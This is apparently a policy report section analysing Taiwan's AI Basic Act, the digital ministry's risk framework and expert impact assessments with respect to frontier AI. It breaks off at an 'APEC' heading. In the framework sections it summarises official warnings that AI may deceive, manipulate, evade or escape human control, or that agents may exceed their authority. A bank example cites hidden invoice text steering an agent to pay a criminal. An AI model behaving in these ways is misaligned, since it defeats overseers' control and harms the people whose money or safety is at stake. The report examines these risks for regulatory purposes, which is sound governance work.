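The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for communications technology. It runs an annual AI conference in Geneva, the AI for Good Global Summit. The first Dialogue was scheduled alongside it. The ITU also helped review the candidates for the scientific panel.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has had its own counterpart to Resolution 2758, Resolution 693, since 1972. Drun and Glaser note that UN agency officials often cite such resolutions when they refuse to admit Taiwan. Taiwan's government therefore has no seat at the ITU. It is less clear how far Taiwanese companies and researchers can take part in the ITU's AI conference and technical work.

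### Who could change the practice

A summit host can invite Taiwan without anyone's permission, but at the UN, how much consent Taiwan needs depends on what it asks for.

Taiwan cannot become a full UN member as long as China uses its veto. China cannot veto observer status in the General Assembly or a UN agency, but that status needs broad support among the members. China says it has diplomatic relations with 183 countries, while only 11 UN members recognise Taipei (its twelfth ally, the Holy See, is not a member). Many of the 183 are friendly to Taiwan, but few would want a public vote on its observer status.

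The passport rule should be the easiest to change. The Secretariat applies it and already makes an exception for Kosovo, so a Secretary-General could probably relax it without a vote. But a Secretary-General needs China's support on many other matters, and Beijing contests even small points. After a few countries raised Taiwan's "participation" in their speeches to the Assembly, China's Permanent Mission to the UN formally objected in its *Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025).

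The practice has not prevented all official contact. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-related body, inspects nuclear material in Taiwan. UN bodies can evidently work with the island when enough powerful members want them to.

Taipei does not seem to have made AI a priority in its own annual campaign for UN participation. *立委團人選出爐！外交部揭聯合國推案3訴求* (高, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry made three points when it launched the campaign on 1 September 2026, none of them about AI: the resolution does not rule out Taiwan's "meaningful participation", Taiwan will maintain the status quo with China, and it is committed to settling disputes peacefully. Later that month the UN ambassadors of five allies wrote to Guterres, but they too asked for Taiwan's inclusion in the UN as a whole, according to Focus Taiwan's *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026).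 The ministry may have raised the panel or the Dialogue elsewhere, but no prominent statement on either is known.

This may be a sensible choice, since the health assembly affects people in Taiwan more directly than a non-binding discussion of AI. It would look less sensible if governments began negotiating a cap on AI chip production at the UN. The Secretariat regards Beijing as Taiwan's representative there, and Beijing could sign the agreement but has no power over the island's factories.

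## What Taiwan's AI Basic Act requires

Taiwan's legislature, which has power over the island's factories and AI companies, passed Taiwan's first general AI law, the AI Basic Act, on 23 December 2025. Nearly all of its 20 articles are instructions to the government. The only duty it clearly places on companies is to put warnings on high-risk products, and that duty applies only after a regulator has decided which products are high-risk. The Act sets no rules for training frontier models and does not mention chips.

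### How the law was made

Legislators proposed an AI law long before the government did. Jason Hsu and others introduced a bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, introduced another in September 2022, according to *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章, 2026). Its author, Chang Chung-hsin, teaches law at Soochow University and used to work at Taiwan's intellectual property office.

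The science council published a government draft on 15 July 2024 and sent it to the cabinet that October. In February 2025 the cabinet handed the work to the digital ministry, which was responsible for risk management and data governance. The legislature began holding hearings in April, according to the ministry's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. The cabinet sent the legislature its own bill on 28 August. The Act came into force on 14 January 2026.

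The parties' best-documented disputes were about who should be in charge. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party did not want the law to name a responsible authority, since basic laws in Taiwan traditionally do not. The Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party, which together have a majority, outvoted it and made the science council the central authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025). The digital ministry does most of the work on risk. The science council also promotes the industry by funding research and running the science parks where TSMC has many of its factories.

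Legislators also insisted on a national AI committee under the premier, although the cabinet had said that existing meetings between ministries could deal with a major AI incident. Another proposal, to make intellectual property protection one of the law's guiding principles, failed. The lead sponsor, the Kuomintang legislator Ko Ju-chun, argued for the law mainly on economic grounds. According to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025), Ko wanted clearer rules for self-driving vehicles and pointed to Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain.

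### Definition and principles

The Office of the President (總統府) published the official Chinese text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026). Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that uses input or sensors, machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment. This is close to the OECD's definition. It clearly covers frontier models but does not seem to cover AI chips, which are components and produce none of these outputs by themselves.

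Under Article 4, the government must follow seven principles when it promotes AI:

- sustainability and well-being, with training to help people adapt to AI
- human autonomy
- privacy, which includes collecting no more personal data than necessary
- security and safety
- transparency, through disclosure or labelling of what AI produces
- fairness, by avoiding bias and discrimination as far as possible
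- accountability, both within an organisation and towards society

The Act's principles of human autonomy and safety are the most relevant to frontier AI. Human autonomy includes allowing human oversight, and safety includes making systems robust and protecting them against attack. In September 2026, people in the American technology industry were debating whether AI could threaten human survival. Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's science council, responded that Taiwan must ensure human autonomy in developing and using AI, according to 台灣大紀元's *降低AI風險 國科會：著重人類自主* (2026). But the Act sets no standard for oversight, such as a rule on who must be able to shut a system down.

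### Harmful uses and warning labels

Article 5 requires the government to prevent AI applications from harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, or damaging social order, national security or the environment. It also covers bias, discrimination, false advertising, misinformation and fabrication. The official text places this duty on the government, not on whoever makes or runs the application, although Focus Taiwan summarised it as a rule that AI applications must not do such harm.

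The list is broad enough to include the severe risks of frontier AI. But the Chinese sentence ends with a phrase about violating relevant laws and regulations, and a company could argue that this phrase applies to the whole list, so that a harm would count only if it were already illegal.

The same article requires clear instructions or warnings on high-risk AI products. The sector regulator decides which products are high-risk, after consulting the digital ministry. Chang reports that the ministry has set up a centre for evaluating AI products to help regulators decide. In *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, Tseng and Cheng expected regulators to later define high-risk AI and write the labelling rules.

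A warning label makes sense for a chatbot that gives children bad advice, for example, but it would not deter someone who wants a model's help designing a weapon.

### The duty to promote AI

The Act is more specific about how the government should promote AI. Article 9 calls for generous budgets within the government's means. Article 10 lists the tools: subsidies, commissions, investment, awards, advice, and tax and financial incentives. The government must also report regularly on the results.

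The government was already spending heavily on AI. The cabinet's main AI programme is due to cost more than NT$130 billion (roughly $4 billion) over four years, according to SETN's *「國家人工智慧戰略特別委員會」首次會議 卓榮泰：積極建構「主權AI」* (2026). In July 2026 the science council approved a record NT$176.8 billion science budget for 2027, though that covers far more than AI (CNA, *116年度科技預算1768億元創高 強化AI新十大建設*, 2026). The government also plans to raise the public sector's computing power from 124 to 449 petaflops by 2028, according to a talk by a deputy head of the National Development Council (王, *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略*, 2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

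Article 11 is the most contested part of the Act. If rules on AI conflict with other rules, officials must give priority to promoting new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles. This provision came from bills by Ko and another legislator, Hsu Yu-chen, and was not in the cabinet's bill.

Chang doubts that it can work as written, because it is unclear which rules it covers. Under Taiwan's general statute on legislation, a specific law prevails over a general one, and a basic law is very general. Article 11 also directs the government to provide "fair use" for AI training. Fair use is a copyright term for using a work without its owner's permission, and only the legislature and the courts can decide what qualifies. Taiwan's intellectual property office said in 2023 that training a model on large numbers of copyrighted works involves copying them and needs permission.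 Copyright may therefore restrict the training of large models in Taiwan more than the AI Basic Act does.

Chang's reasoning also applies to a cap on AI chip production. If the legislature enacted one, Article 11 would probably not defeat it, because the new law would be more specific. The article could cause more trouble if ministers tried to impose a cap through a vaguely worded power in an older law. A chipmaker could then argue that officials must choose the interpretation that favours new technology, although it is uncertain whether Article 11 covers chip production at all.

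### Who has to act, and what happens if nobody does

Many articles assign a duty to "the government" without naming a ministry. Article 2 makes the science council the central authority and gives matters within a particular field to that field's regulator. Ministries could therefore disagree about which of them is responsible for a duty. The table shows the main duties and what happens in practice if the responsible body does nothing.

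| Article | Who must act | What they must do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sector regulators, consulting the digital ministry | Decide which AI products are high-risk and need warnings | No product needs a warning under the Act |
| 6 | The premier | Run a national AI committee and set national guidelines | Ministries carry on without common guidelines |
| 10 | The government | Subsidise and promote AI, and publish results | Support depends on other laws and budgets |
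| 11 | The government | Support AI development and favour new technology when rules conflict | Officials apply the ordinary rules on conflicts between laws |
| 12 | The government | Work on international cooperation | Nothing changes |
| 16 | The digital ministry, then sector regulators | Write a risk framework, then binding rules for each field | Only existing laws apply |
| 17 | The government | Settle who is liable for high-risk uses and how victims get compensation | Ordinary law decides who pays |
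| 18 | Every ministry | Revise its laws and rules by 14 January 2028 | Old rules stay in force |
| 19 | Every agency that uses AI | Assess the risks and set internal rules | The Act provides no penalty |

The Act does not punish officials who miss a deadline, and it gives the public no express right to sue them. The legislature can pressure ministers by questioning them or cutting their budgets, as it could before the Act.

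Article 18 includes a stopgap for the two years in which ministries are revising their rules. If existing law does not cover a matter, the sector regulator consults the science council and applies the Act directly. This could help with a new kind of AI product, but it is unlikely to support a heavy restriction on a company, because the Act contains principles and no specific prohibitions.

Article 12, a single sentence on international cooperation, names no forum and does not authorise the government to accept any limits. But it gives the digital ministry a clear basis in domestic law for seeking a place in bodies such as the network of AI safety institutes.

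### How the Act applies to frontier AI

A deputy digital minister told a seminar in New York in September 2026 that Taiwan is using the Act and the risk framework, and working with ministries and industry, to keep AI safe and trustworthy (謝, 2026, *數發部侯宜秀次長於聯大周邊會議專題演講 籲共塑「AI 向善」未來*).

If a company in Taiwan trained a frontier AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the Act would not require the company to tell anyone about the training, test the model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft.

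Some laws elsewhere impose extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a computing threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Taiwan's Act has no such threshold, so it treats the largest models the same as small ones.

If the company released the model and it caused harm, Article 16 would require a sector regulator to restrict or ban it "in accordance with laws and regulations", so the regulator would need a power from another statute. The law firm K&L Gates, in *New Development* (2025), read the cabinet's bill as requiring the digital ministry to write regulations that restricted or banned harmful applications. The final text divides that job among all the sector regulators. It contains no fines or other penalties for companies.

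Developers have no duty to report accidents, so the company would not have to report the incident either. Article 6 requires the premier's committee to hold a special meeting after a sudden emergency or major event. That could be useful in a crisis, but without a report from the developer, the committee might learn of an accident from the news.

#### The research exemption

Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk uses of AI, and to set up remedies, compensation or insurance for people they harm. Research and development is exempt until the AI is put to actual use. The exemption ends earlier if a developer tests the system in a real environment, or uses the results to provide a product or service. According to K&L Gates, the exemption was meant to avoid interfering with academic and industrial research.

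The exemption is reasonable for a university laboratory working on a small model. But all of a frontier model's training, and much of its testing, takes place before release, when some of the most serious accidents could already happen. Someone could steal the model's file, or the model could escape its operators' control during a test. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers a company that keeps a powerful model unreleased but uses it for its own engineering.

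The exemption only keeps research out of the special liability rules that the government is supposed to create. Ordinary civil and criminal law still apply if a laboratory injures someone, but those laws deal mainly with harm after it has happened. The Act adds nothing that would make a developer take precautions during training.

For now, these gaps matter less in Taiwan than they would in the United States or China, because the leading AI developers are not based in Taiwan. The National Development Council official acknowledged that Taiwan has considerable room to improve at developing models. Foreign companies could still train models in Taiwanese data centres, and people in Taiwan use frontier models made abroad.

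#### No rule on chips

The Act does not mention chips, semiconductors or computing power. A cap on AI chip production would need a legal basis elsewhere, such as in Taiwan's trade laws.

This omission is weak evidence about whether Taipei would accept a cap. Legislators could have addressed chips and chose not to, but no government is known to have asked them for a production limit, and the EU's AI Act does not limit chip production either. The articles on promotion are somewhat better evidence. Both the cabinet and the opposition supported a law that commits the government to building more AI infrastructure, so a proposal to slow the supply of AI chips would conflict with a policy the main parties share. It would not contradict the Act, however, which also obliges the government to guard against threats to life and national security.

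### The argument over soft law

Chang classes the Act as soft law because it addresses the government and sets out principles without penalties. This classification groups Taiwan with the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, while the European Union and South Korea have chosen hard law, under which companies can be punished for violations. The label describes the Act's effect on companies better than its legal form, since soft law usually means voluntary guidelines and the Act is a statute that binds ministries.

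Chang considers the lack of penalties a smaller flaw than the Act's failure to spell out what basic rights people have as AI spreads. Without such rights, a person harmed by an AI system has little in the Act to rely on when a ministry has failed to do its job.

The Act also has defenders. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* presents the 20-article law as an example for the region. K&L Gates describes the cabinet's approach as setting core principles first and leaving detailed rules for later. There are practical reasons for this. More than six years passed between the first bill and the final law, and a ministry can change a regulation much faster than that. A financial regulator also knows more about how banks use AI than the science council does. And basic laws in Taiwan are meant to set a direction for more specific laws, as Chang accepts.

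This defence is persuasive for banks and hospitals, whose regulators already have inspectors and powers to punish, but it is much weaker for frontier AI. A general-purpose model can write a loan assessment, a diagnosis or a computer virus, so it does not belong to any one sector. The financial regulator can control how a bank uses the model, but it has no obvious reason to examine how the developer trained it. The digital ministry would be the natural choice for that job, but its main tasks under the Act are to write the risk framework, provide testing tools and help other regulators. It would need a further law to supervise frontier developers properly.

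### What the government has done so far

The cabinet announced the National AI Strategy Special Committee on 21 May 2026, four months after the Act took effect. Premier Cho Jung-tai told government agencies to finish assessing the risks of their own AI use by July and to adopt internal rules within a year, according to *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* (Chung, 2026). The science council was to draft the national guidelines for the committee to review.

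Cho chaired the committee's first meeting on 23 June. The committee brings together ministers, experts, industry, civil groups and local leaders. *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席* (陳, 2026) reports that two members, Taipei mayor Chiang Wan-an and Taichung mayor Lu Shiow-yen, were absent. Both belong to the Kuomintang, the party that had pushed for the committee.

The meeting set "sovereign AI" as the main goal, meaning AI built on Taiwan's own data and democratic values. It chose education, medicine, finance and justice as the first fields for demonstrating it, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). Cho also spoke of responsible AI and repeated the Act's seven principles. The national guidelines had not yet been written, and there has been no public sign since then of a finished version or a second meeting. The law requires only one meeting a year, so the committee has met its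 minimum for 2026.

When the legislature passed the Act, it also adopted resolutions calling for studies of AI's effects on children, human rights and gender. The digital ministry had published all three studies by 19 July. CNA's *AI應用兒少、人權與性別影響評估 專家示警深偽風險高* (2026) reports that the experts consulted ranked deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) among the top three risks in each study. Given the subjects chosen, such harms were likely to rank above the severe risks of frontier AI.

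Ministries are also preparing related laws and guidance, including bills on sharing government data and on health insurance data, and guidelines on generative AI and copyright. None of them is aimed at frontier developers.

No sector regulator is publicly known to have issued a binding rule under the Act. Regulators still have until January 2028, and the digital ministry issued the risk framework they are supposed to base their rules on only in July 2026.

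## How Taiwan's risk framework treats dangerous AI

The risk framework took effect on 7 July 2026, the day the digital ministry announced it, CNA reported. It is the closest thing Taiwan has to a written government view on frontier AI. The ministry lists deception, manipulation and acquiring resources among the dangerous capabilities AI may have, and warns that a system with them could get out of control. But it asks regulators to examine AI one use at a time, within the industry each supervises, which suits a bank's software much better than the general-purpose model behind it.

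### The four steps

The risk framework sets out a procedure that each sector regulator should follow when it writes its AI rules. The regulator fills in the official form, not the company:

1. It lists the ways its industry uses AI or plans to. For each use it records the purpose, the technology and who develops, runs, uses or is affected by the system.
2. It checks the use against a table of 20 risk types and marks each type "yes", "no" or "not applicable".
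3. It assesses whether each risk marked "yes" could cause serious harm. One such risk is enough to make the use high-risk.
4. It checks whether existing laws and other measures cover the risks, and plans new ones where they fall short.

In the second step, "not applicable" means that a use has no source of the risk, and "no" means that the risk is relevant in principle but falls below the threshold for identifying it. The ministry does not define this threshold, so a regulator could drop a risk before anyone has asked how bad it might be.

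The responses in the fourth step range from mild to severe. A regulator can help an industry write its own standards, advise small firms or run training. It can require companies to supply documents or label content made by AI. For greater risks, it can consider requiring approval before use, outside audits, and logs of what the system did. If a use could cause the harms listed in Article 5 of the AI Basic Act and current technology cannot control the risk, the regulator should restrict or ban that use under its own laws.

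Prior approval and outside audits would probably be the most useful of these tools for a frontier model, but regulators only have to consider them.

### Judging harm before safeguards

The regulator has to judge how severe a risk is from the AI application's own characteristics, ignoring whatever existing laws, administrative measures or technical controls do to reduce the danger. Possible harm counts, even if none has occurred yet. The regulator considers these safeguards only in the fourth step, when it decides whether more are necessary.

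A use of AI is high-risk if it could seriously harm national security, social order, the environment, or people's fundamental rights, lives or property. The duties on warnings and liability in Articles 5 and 17 of the Act then apply.

This rule is sensible for dangerous systems, because safeguards can fail and a regulator may find it hard to check a company's claims about them. It could also cover many ordinary uses. The ministry sets no minimum probability and does not define "serious", although an annex gives examples, such as credit refusals that the applicant cannot appeal and systematic discrimination in hiring. A regulator that followed the annex closely might put warnings on so many products that people stopped reading them.

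The regulator can also mark a risk "hard to judge". It must then monitor the use, collect data and assess the risk again next time, but the duties for high-risk uses do not apply. Experts disagree widely about the severe risks of frontier AI, so a cautious official could keep marking them "hard to judge" for years.

The ministry has not settled how the rule applies to a model's training. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons. If that training counts as a technical control, the regulator must judge what the model could do without it. If it counts as one of the application's characteristics, the same model looks much safer.

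### The 20 risk types

The ministry sorts its risk types into three groups: flaws in an AI system's technical design, problems that arise once people use it, and effects on society and the environment. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compiles a similar list from 65 earlier classifications. That list, widely known as the MIT (Massachusetts Institute of Technology) AI Risk Repository, has 24 categories. The table shows the closest categories beside each Taiwanese type.

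| Group | Taiwan's risk type | Closest MIT category |
|---|---|---|
| A. Technical design | A1. Security flaws and attacks | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| | A2. Lack of transparency or explainability | Lack of transparency or interpretability |
| | A3. Behaviour departing from human intent and social values | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
| | A4. Dangerous capabilities | AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
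| | A5. Harm to privacy and breaches of data protection law | Compromise of privacy |
| | A6. Infringement of intellectual property | None of its own |
| | A7. Unfair discrimination or bias | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups |
| | A8. False or misleading information | False or misleading information |
| B. Use after deployment | B1. Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance and unsafe use |
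| | B2. Loss of human autonomy | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| | B3. Generating illegal content | Exposure to toxic content |
| | B4. Fraud and misuse of deepfakes | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| | B5. Use in cyberattacks | Part of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" |
| | B6. Agents exceeding their authority | Partly multi-agent risks |
| C. Society and environment | C1. Disorderly competition between firms and states | Competitive dynamics |
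| | C2. Concentrated power and unfair distribution of benefits | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| | C3. Greater inequality and worse jobs | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
| | C4. Loss of value in human creative work | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| | C5. Environmental harm | Environmental harm |
| | C6. Cognitive warfare and information sovereignty | Partly disinformation and influence at scale |

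"Cognitive warfare" is a common term in Taiwan for attempts to manipulate public opinion, for example before an election.

### The types that concern frontier AI

#### Behaviour departing from human intent (A3)

The ministry warns that an AI system with badly set goals may act against its developer's intentions or society's values, with unexpected results that are hard to correct. This is a mild description of what researchers call misalignment. The ministry used stronger language a few months earlier, in a questionnaire it sent to experts in January 2026. It wrote that such a system might manipulate or deceive people or evade control, and that a highly autonomous one might improve itself and escape human control.

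The ministry's reasons for dropping those sentences are unknown. Some of their content moved to the entry on dangerous capabilities, so the ministry may only have been tidying the text. But the annex also makes misaligned behaviour seem relatively mild. The only examples it gives of serious harm from it are systematic violations of personal dignity and damage to public ethical standards, and none involve national security or human life.

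#### Dangerous capabilities (A4)

According to the ministry, an AI system may be able to deceive, manipulate, acquire resources by itself or develop new abilities. It may have these capabilities by design, develop them itself or learn them from its environment. If someone misuses them or the system gets out of control, the damage could be large-scale and hard to foresee.

The annex gives four examples of serious harm:

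- for national security, someone uses an AI system to produce information about controlled dangerous substances, or to help obtain it
- for human life, an automated system runs out of control and causes an industrial or traffic accident
- for property, the country's financial settlement and clearing system is paralysed
- for social order, AI sets off large-scale unrest or a regional conflict

The ministry left the boxes for fundamental rights and the environment blank, but a regulator can still find serious harm where a box is blank. The ministry describes all the examples in the annex as illustrations, not real situations in Taiwan.

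This entry is the best evidence that Taiwan's government officially recognises the severe risks of frontier AI. It covers misuse by people and loss of control. No summit host or foreign government is known to have asked for it. The entry does not show how likely officials think either is, or what Taiwan would give up to prevent them.

#### Agents exceeding their authority (B6)

An AI agent plans its own steps, uses outside tools and keeps working on a complex task. The ministry warns that an agent may drift from its instructions because its goal was incomplete or its surroundings changed, and may gain access to systems without permission. Several agents may also trigger one another in a chain reaction that nobody foresaw and people cannot stop in time.

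The annex gives examples of four of the six kinds of harm: an agent breaks into government or critical infrastructure systems, gives commands that endanger people in a hospital or factory, makes unauthorised financial transactions, or joins other agents in causing a chain of service failures. These are more concrete than the examples for misaligned behaviour, and a regulator could use them with little change.

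#### Racing between firms and states (C1)

The ministry recognises that companies or countries competing for an advantage in AI may deploy systems before testing them fully. This pressure is one of the main arguments for international limits on AI, since a government may fear that it will fall behind if it slows down alone.

The annex's examples of harm, however, describe a few suppliers controlling core AI technology and key industries suffering when supply stops. The ministry evidently had Taiwan's dependence on foreign AI in mind. Other governments could raise the same concern about their dependence on Taiwan's chips.

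#### Concentrated computing power (C2)

Advanced AI takes enormous computing resources, expertise and money, so a few organisations may monopolise the most influential technology. The harm described in the annex is that small companies, research institutes and remote communities cannot get equal access to computing power.

This concern would tend to count against a chip cap. If fewer AI chips were available, their price would probably rise, and the largest companies could best afford them. The concern about racing supports a cap, because one covering all the main producers would slow everyone at once. The ministry doesn't weigh the two concerns against each other or discuss limiting chip production.

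### How the list differs from MIT's

The ministry probably adapted its list from the MIT repository, directly or through another document. Many of the names match, and so do some of the descriptions. In both, for instance, the entry on human autonomy covers people delegating key decisions to AI as well as AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. The ministry does not cite the repository. The only outside standards it names are two from the International Organization for Standardization on managing AI risk, which it recommends to companies.

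Taiwan's list covers 21 of the 24 MIT categories at least in part. The documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mentioned 8 on average and 19 at most, and only a quarter of the documents covered dangerous capabilities. Taiwan's breadth is less impressive because the ministry adapted its list from a comprehensive one, which brought in the unusual risks along with the familiar ones.

The additions are more informative because officials had to decide to make them. The July framework has 20 risk types, up from 18 in the January questionnaire. The two new ones are cognitive warfare and agents that exceed their authority. MIT's category for multi-agent risks covers chain reactions between AI systems, but MIT has no separate category for a single agent that goes beyond its permissions. MIT does cover disinformation campaigns, though without the idea of information sovereignty. Taiwan also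 gives intellectual property its own type and replaces MIT's "toxic content" with illegal content, which it ties to specific Taiwanese laws.

Three MIT categories have no counterpart in Taiwan's list: governance failure, AI systems that lack capability or robustness, and the welfare and rights of AI. Omitting governance failure is awkward because the framework relies on many separate regulators, and a risk that none of them handles would be a governance failure.

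The treatment of weapons matters more for frontier AI. MIT's category for cyberattacks also covers the development of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and its description of dangerous capabilities mentions weapons again. Taiwan kept cyberattacks but left weapons out of both descriptions. The only remaining reference is the annex's example about controlled dangerous substances, and the main table doesn't mention AI that helps someone build a biological weapon.

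### A bank's AI agent on the official form

Suppose Taiwanese banks want to let an AI agent pay their business customers' bills. The agent would read invoices, decide which are due and send the money. The Financial Supervisory Commission regulates banks, so it would clearly be the body to fill in the form. It would complete one form for this use across the industry and a separate one for another use, such as assessing loans.

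In the first part of the form, it would describe the payment process and name the technology, a large language model connected to the bank's payment system. It would list the model's developer, the banks, their customers and the people being paid. It would then go through all 20 risk types. The table shows five sample entries with invented details.

| Risk type | What could happen | Serious harm, ignoring safeguards? | Existing measures | Possible new measure |
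|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their authority (B6) | The agent makes payments that nobody authorised | Yes, to property | Payment limits: partial cover | A person approves large payments |
| Security flaws and attacks (A1) | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a criminal | Yes, to property | Fraud monitoring: partial cover | An outside firm tests the agent before use |
| Lack of transparency (A2) | The bank cannot explain a payment | Hard to judge | Transaction records: partial cover | The bank logs each step the agent takes |
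| Dangerous capabilities (A4) | The agent disrupts the national clearing system | Hard to judge | None | The commission monitors incidents |
| Loss of value in creative work (C4) | Not applicable | | | |

The first row is enough to classify the use as high-risk, because the annex lists major losses from an agent's unauthorised transactions as an example of serious harm. Payment limits do not matter at this stage, so even if a bank capped every payment at a small sum, the commission would still have to require a warning and decide who pays when the agent makes a mistake.

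The limits do matter in the last step. If the commission found that they could effectively prevent the harm, it would mark the cover as "sufficient" and would not need to plan a further measure for that risk. Here it marked the cover as partial, so it has to plan one and state on the form whether that measure might hold back AI innovation.

The entry on dangerous capabilities is harder to fill in, and two careful regulators could answer it differently. One bank's agent seems unlikely to stop the whole clearing system. But the test is only whether serious harm is possible, and the annex lists this harm, so a strict official would answer "yes".

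On the whole, the form works well for this case because the use is specific, the regulator already supervises the banks, and the likely harms are familiar. The commission can require a person's approval for large payments without understanding how the developer trained the model.

### A general-purpose model trained abroad

Suppose an American company releases a frontier model that people in Taiwan can use through its website. The company has no licence from any Taiwanese regulator.

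The first box is already difficult to fill in, because it requires one specific use and the model has thousands. Regulators could divide the uses among themselves and each complete a reasonable form for its own field, but an ability to deceive or acquire resources is a property of the model itself, not of any field.

The annex gives the example of someone using AI to get information about controlled dangerous substances. The health ministry might handle the case if the substance is a virus, and the environment ministry if it is a toxic chemical. The digital ministry knows the most about AI models. The framework does not assign the case to any of them, and it has no rule for uses that fall under several regulators or none. The premier's AI committee could ask one ministry to take the lead, but nothing in the procedure would prompt it to.

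A regulator that did take the case would lack information. The form lists the type of model, its data and where it runs as suggested details, but it doesn't cover how much computation went into training or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The regulator can demand documents from the businesses it supervises, which would include a Taiwanese bank that uses the model but probably not the American developer.

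Taiwan's handling of AI-generated images shows how its officials deal with foreign technology companies in practice. The digital ministry has been meeting Google, Meta and the messaging company LINE since early 2026 to persuade them to label such images clearly, according to Newtalk's *數發部擬推3機制 促Meta等平台落實AI生成影像標示* (2026). It wants users to declare AI images and platforms to detect undeclared ones, with a complaints channel for any the platforms miss. An official said Google was moving fastest, Meta was still making technical adjustments, and LINE would start with public content such as advertisements.

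The digital ministry can therefore take up a problem that crosses sectors, and large foreign companies will talk to it. But platforms can add a label with little effort. Handing over safety tests or delaying a release would be a much bigger demand on a developer, and Taiwan is a small part of the developer's market.

### Military uses, private firms and the promotion of industry

The framework covers only civilian AI. Defence law governs the development and use of military AI. Taiwan has more reason than most places to develop military AI, so the exclusion could leave out some of the island's most dangerous systems. But the ministry did not apply the exclusion consistently. The annex mentions a major defence decision system whose algorithm nobody can audit, which looks like a military use.

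The framework places no direct duties on private companies, as Tseng and Cheng point out in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*. Companies that develop or use AI will have to follow whatever rules regulators later base on it, according to Tseng in *Taiwan's AI Risk Classification Framework*. How strictly Taiwan regulates these companies therefore depends on rules that mostly have not been written yet.

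As an early follow-up, the digital and labour ministries planned to publish guidelines in October 2026 on AI in hiring, staff appraisal, monitoring and dismissal. A deputy digital minister described them as general principles, with no penalties for now (Yam News, *侯宜秀預告職場AI指引，招募、監控與資遣列入規畫*, 2026).

The ministry also puts innovation and industrial development at the framework's core, and tells regulators to prioritise support and guidance. When regulators assess a risk, they must also consider what society loses by not adopting AI. This is fair for a tool that helps doctors find tumours, but it could tilt decisions about frontier models towards adoption, because the benefits are easy to describe and the worst harms have not happened.

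### The three impact assessments

The digital ministry also asked experts to score AI risks for the three studies the legislature had requested, on children and young people, human rights, and gender. The ministry released the studies on 22 March 2026, according to its *AI Impact Assessment*, when the framework was still a draft.

All three reports draw on one questionnaire, sent out between 27 January and 13 February. The ministry received 38 valid responses from government agencies and from specialists in law, child welfare, gender equality, information technology and industry. The human rights report acknowledges that there was too little time to hear properly from the people AI affects most, and that the scores record only what these respondents thought at the time.

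Each report covers 18 scenarios. The respondents rated how likely each one was in Taiwan and how much damage it would do, both from 1 to 5. The ministry then multiplied the averages:

risk value = average likelihood × average impact

The result can range from 1 to 25. The table gives the three highest scores in each report, including the children's report and the gender report.

| Report | Highest | Second | Third |
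|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young people | Deepfake fraud and sexual extortion (18.62) | Algorithms that push certain content (18.06) | Unsuitable content made or spread by AI (17.22) |
| Human rights | Cyberattacks made easier by AI (19.11) | Illegal or harmful content (18.96) | Deepfakes (18.60) |
| Gender | Deepfakes (19.52) | AI messages used for harassment and fraud (18.06) | Content involving gender-based violence (18.02) |

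The ministry warns against comparing scores between reports. Within each one, the respondents put harms that are already common at the top.

None of the scenarios the experts scored covered loss of control. The questionnaire defined one risk type as including systems that escape human control, but the scenarios under that heading described everyday software that pushes online games at children, matches people on dating sites or pursues efficiency targets at the public's expense.

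The scenario closest to loss of control is in the human rights part. It describes AI that can deceive, manipulate, evade oversight or help with cyberattacks, and it ranked 13th of 18, with a score of 15.19. That score is weak evidence about loss of control, because the scenario combines several abilities and concerns their effect on individuals. The report's examples are investment advice and explanations of welfare benefits. Its table gives the scenario 4.14 for likelihood and 3.67 for impact, but its text states that the experts rated impact higher, which would suggest a rare but grave danger.

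The scoring method would have ranked loss of control low in any case. A catastrophe that everyone rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact would score 5. The lowest score in any of the three reports was 10.69, so the catastrophe would have come last in all of them. The July framework would class a use that could cause the same catastrophe as high-risk, because serious harm only has to be possible. The framework is therefore the better of the ministry's two methods for assessing rare disasters.

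Given the subjects the legislature chose, the missing scenario is weak evidence that officials were unconcerned. Still, the exercise gave the government no expert estimate of that risk. MODA is considering a permanent system of regular assessments, but it would cover the same three subjects.

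## What Taiwan's government has said about AI risk

Taiwan's ministers talk about AI often, mainly to promote the industry, seek help with cybersecurity or present Taiwan as a trustworthy partner. The government has also joined a few non-binding international texts on digital policy and AI. No Taiwanese official appears to have publicly supported or opposed a limit on AI chip production, though a remark in a legislative committee or a private meeting could easily have gone unnoticed.

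### APEC

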